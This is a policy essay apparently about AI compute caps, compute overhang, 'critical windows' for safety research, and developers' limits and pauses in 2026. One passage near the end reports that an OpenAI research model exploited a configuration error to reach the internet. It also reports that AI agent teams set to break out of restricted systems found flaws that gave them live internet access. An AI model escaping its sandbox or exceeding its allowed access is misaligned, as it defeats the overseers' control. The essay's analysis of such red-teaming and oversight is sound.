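Preparation secures half the benefit if, for example, harm in the dangerous case builds up steadily over two years and governments act after one. Preparation would be worth 6.75 if they acted after six months and 2.25 if they acted after eighteen. A government that could impose a cap on the day returns steepened would get the full 9 and have no reason to adopt one earlier. But a late cap would be worthless against harm that came all at once, such as a model permanently escaping human control.

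AISI's wrong forecast about Zero Energy suggests that warnings can fail. OpenAI's Pachocki describes how returns could steepen with even less notice. He thinks AI could make a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, like its sudden run of results in mathematics. He also thinks alignment and monitoring probably wouldn't advance fast enough for developers to use all of those discoveries safely.

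This is a forecast by analogy, and Pachocki concedes that deep learning research depends more on experiments than mathematics does. But the idea has some basis, since AI has already contributed to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. If he is right, governments might have months rather than years to respond, which favours having a rule in force beforehand. A FLOP ceiling might be the wrong rule, though, because the sudden improvement would come from better methods, many of which developers could use without exceeding the ceiling.

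A binding cap can also keep officials from seeing the warning they are waiting for. If nobody may train a model above 10^25 FLOP, officials have to extrapolate from smaller models to predict what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could do. Extrapolation would have misled anyone who tried to predict mathematical ability from models that still scored no better than chance. Raising the cap in steps provides more evidence, because each step permits a somewhat larger model that can be tested before the next step. This works only if a dangerous ability appears in tests before it does serious damage.

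Governments would need to lower some caps as well as raise them, because a cap that could only rise would lose its protection as models came to need less compute. Barnett's *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. Even at the low end, a cap fixed in FLOP would have to fall by two-thirds each year to forbid the same capability. At the high end, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^24 in less than 14 months.

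### Preparing without imposing a cap

Preparation is attractive because it lets people keep the benefits of AI until there is evidence of danger. The Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* is about whether AI systems that design better AI justify slowing down. Its introduction gives better alignment and tighter security at biology laboratories as examples of what people could do with the extra time. The institute's plan is to redirect compute and staff only after automated research crosses a threshold of severe risk. In the three-state example, this plan gives up nothing in the harmless case if the threshold is in the right place.

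The case against waiting is that governments may lose the ability to act. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make later restraint harder. He rates four as reversible, including growing political influence for AI companies and states refusing inspection. He rates six as difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips, and five as almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms, new approaches to AI, and the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Because the point of no return may pass unnoticed, Barnett recommends acting early, with measures that he says would cost relatively little today.

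A government could prevent at least some of these without a cap. Most AI computing power is in a few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Inspectors could register those chips now, while they are easy to find, and let developers use as many as they like. Barnett himself notes that governments need largely the same infrastructure to steer or slow AI as to stop it. A reporting requirement such as the one in Aguirre's plan could therefore provide much of the monitoring that an early cap would build.

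Registering chips doesn't stop algorithms from improving, and judging by Barnett's count of innovations, a cap on training compute may not do much to stop them either. He thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. An early cap would therefore preserve this part of the option only if it covered much more than large training runs.

An early cap has two clearer advantages over preparation. It can prevent the training of a dangerous model that nobody recognised as dangerous beforehand, and it gives states and developers less time to find ways around it. Barnett warns that states expecting a future ban might stockpile chips, and a developer expecting one might hurry to finish its largest run. Announcing a cap years ahead could therefore bring forward some of the training it was meant to control.

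A ceiling slightly above the largest existing run, as Aguirre's was in 2025, would be a compromise. It would never bind if returns stayed flat and developers stopped scaling up. But the law and the inspectors' method for counting compute would already be in place if returns steepened and developers began to train much larger models. However, developers may keep scaling even when the public gains little from it. If training compute grew fivefold a year, developers would reach a ceiling of ten times the compute of today's largest run in about 17 months.

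### Overhang when a cap ends

The main objection to an early cap is that lifting it could turn several years of gradual progress into a sudden jump, leaving people less time to respond to each new ability. Chips and methods would keep improving under the cap, and developers could use this accumulated progress, called overhang, all at once when governments lifted the cap.

The size of the jump would depend on why AI improves. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, compares two extremes. In one, a developer released from a cap immediately catches up with where it would have been. In the other, it resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves it permanently two years behind. Stein-Perlman suggests asking how much worse than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been almost as good, developers mostly need compute and could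 catch up quickly, but if it would have been much worse, they also need the intervening years of research.

He expects the truth to lie between the extremes, and gives several reasons to doubt that developers would catch up completely. A developer learns from each training run how to do the next one, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better after a run of 10^27. Better models also bring in revenue, investment and talented researchers, and help with the research itself. A cap weakens all of these while it lasts.

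Overhang also matters only if the cap ends suddenly or developers evade it, because what developers could do without a cap does no harm while the cap is in force. A law might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or politicians might repeal it after a rival country made an alarming advance. AI Impacts therefore recommends deciding in advance what will replace a cap, and suggests raising the cap gradually.

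The timing of a pause can matter as much as its length. felipecalerof uses "critical window" for the range of capability in which people can do the most to prepare for a danger without yet facing much of it. In this window, safety researchers can study models that closely resemble the dangerous ones and use those models in their research. A short pause long before the window may not give researchers any more time within it.

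Suppose capability is at 50 and normally rises by 10 points a year, and the critical window runs from 70 to 80. After a pause, capability rises by 15 points a year until it reaches the level it would have had without the pause. Each pause in the table lasts six months.

| Restriction | Enters the window | Leaves the window | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
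| Pause starting now | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| Pause starting in month 18 | Month 28 | Month 36 | 8 months |
| Pause starting in month 30 | Month 24 | Month 40 | 16 months |
| Cap that lets capability rise 5 points a year from month 24 | Month 24 | Month 48 | 24 months |

An immediate pause changes nothing, because developers catch up before they reach the window. A pause just before the window makes things worse, because developers pass through it while catching up. A pause inside the window adds four months, and a slowly rising cap adds a year.

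The table makes early pauses look worse than the evidence justifies. If capability resumed growing at its old rate instead of catching up, a pause starting in month 18 would delay the window by six months, and the window would still last a year. Companies could use those six months to fix the software flaws that existing models can find. The extra time would add little, though, for research that needs models close to the dangerous ones.

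Nobody knows exactly where such a window begins, and felipecalerof expects usefulness to rise gradually rather than within fixed limits. Staying in the window also gives thieves longer to steal a powerful model's weights, and more developers may acquire similar abilities in the meantime. Once people have done most of what they can at one level of capability, they may need slightly better models to learn more. felipecalerof therefore prefers a cap that rises at an adjustable rate.

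### Whether flat returns shrink the overhang

If returns to compute are flat, the overhang from unused chips is also small. If training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, a two-year freeze holds back a 25-fold increase. On Hoffmann and colleagues' curve, using all of that compute at once would cut reducible loss by about 38 percent. If the curve's exponent were a tenth as large, the cut would be about 5 percent. Critics who say the forbidden runs would have achieved little can't also object that allowing them all at once would be dangerous, unless they expect the curve to change.

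Methods that accumulate unused during the cap could change the curve. Many methods wouldn't accumulate, since a ceiling in FLOP lets developers use any improvement that works below it, but those that pay off only in larger models would. In the extreme formula from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. If A stays at 100, raising the cap on T from 100 to 1,000 makes models ten times as capable. If researchers have raised A to 1,000 in the meantime, the same change makes them a hundred times as capable.

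A flat curve shows what more compute would do with today's methods, but a developer released from a cap would use whatever methods exist by then. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that some algorithms work much better at large scale is thin, but it is a reason not to assume that the jump in capability after a cap is lifted would be small. AI-assisted research could add to these methods if it found ideas that nobody was allowed to test at full scale under the cap.

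Overhang can also weaken a cap before anyone lifts it. As chips and methods improve, more people can afford to exceed the ceiling, and each of them would gain more by doing so. felipecalerof sees this as a reason to let capability rise during a slowdown, which relieves some of the pressure to exceed the cap. That pressure would disappear if progress reached a natural limit, for example if the plateau turned out to be permanent.

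In the three-state example, the cap could collapse in the one state where it is valuable. If there were a 40 percent chance of that, and nothing else went wrong, the cap's value would fall from 9 to 5.4. If the sudden jump also did $20 billion more harm than gradual progress, it would fall to 4.2, slightly below the value of preparation. Preparation has a similar weakness, since a government that waited would have to pass a new law despite the same commercial pressure. Keeping an existing cap might be easier than passing a new law, but a government would need to plan the cap's end as carefully as its start.

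### Adjustable limits proposed by developers

In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits that would change as AI and safety methods improved. In the essay that disclosed OpenAI's losses, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before exceeding it, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then agree on the next limit. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki gave no figure for the first limit and no starting date, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea.

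When pretraining methods improve, a compute cap permits a better model, but a limit on loss doesn't, so a developer close to the loss limit would have to use less compute. Officials therefore wouldn't need to keep lowering the loss limit to match algorithmic progress. However, a loss limit would leave developers with more unused capacity, because they would accumulate better pretraining methods as well as chips. They could also still improve models through reinforcement learning and inference, unless the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal covered those.

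On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to call for limits on how far AI may surpass people. They also wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes Altman as saying that the limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety and human abilities grow. He didn't say when they might be tightened. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that he and Pachocki have separately called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. Such a body might provide the missing power to tighten the limits.

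Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected a full pause the same day. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that stopping was infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits were great, and developers could build it safely. He nevertheless wanted companies to slow down during what he considers a treacherous period, and set out five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them:

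- Companies assess the risks when they begin training or internal use of a new frontier model, as well as before its release, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or approved outsiders test and audit models, and authorities can stop the training, use or release of one that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator can extend the wait.
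- Models that reach a given capability must meet matching safety and security standards, or authorities can block their training or deployment.

The waiting period is meant to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and to give researchers time to study a new model before it helps build another. It resembles a pause inside felipecalerof's critical window, because it begins after a more capable model exists. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research if it judges that internal use is safe.

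### Developers' pauses in 2026

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to better protect the model's weights and improve alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with the improvements by then. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

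Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay, though by no means all. This is a modest example of overhang, since Anthropic will start the postponed run with methods it wouldn't have had in November.

Outsiders can't easily judge what Anthropic lost by the delay or what the delay achieved. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original start date, and that the company had already told prospective investors in October of a delay lasting more than a month. Anthropic released new products before and during the delay, so customers lost nothing immediately. In an earlier case, Amodei said that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. That was a delay in release, and a competitor that kept training could still overtake the company.

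Amodei's policy also depends on good warnings. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks the company would discover this and then stop. A legal cap would still require such judgements, but it could leave them to people with less to gain from continuing.

OpenAI's pause in September was shorter and followed a definite warning. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the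 weaknesses, tightened network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference with its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days.

The episode shows that a developer can stop quickly, make specific improvements and start again, but not that the improvements were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI alone decided when to resume. A government running an adjustable cap would need a more independent test.

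None of these proposals and pauses sets a ceiling on training or R&D compute, although some of them would restrict its use.

| Measure | What it limits | Effect on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's successive limits | Pretraining loss, along with other measurements | Developers near the limit must use less as methods improve |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | How far AI surpasses people | Depends on a measure they have not defined |
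| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve the next | No direct limit |
| Amodei's capability standards | Models with inadequate safety or security | Authorities could stop a run of any size |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Start date of one run | Postpones the run without making it smaller |
| OpenAI's September pause | Reinforcement learning and internal inference | Stopped some training for 11 days |

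None of the three proposals assumes flat returns either. Amodei had already written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had been advancing drastically fast since the summer, and he wanted capabilities to grow more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Pachocki expects small improvements in loss to bring new abilities.
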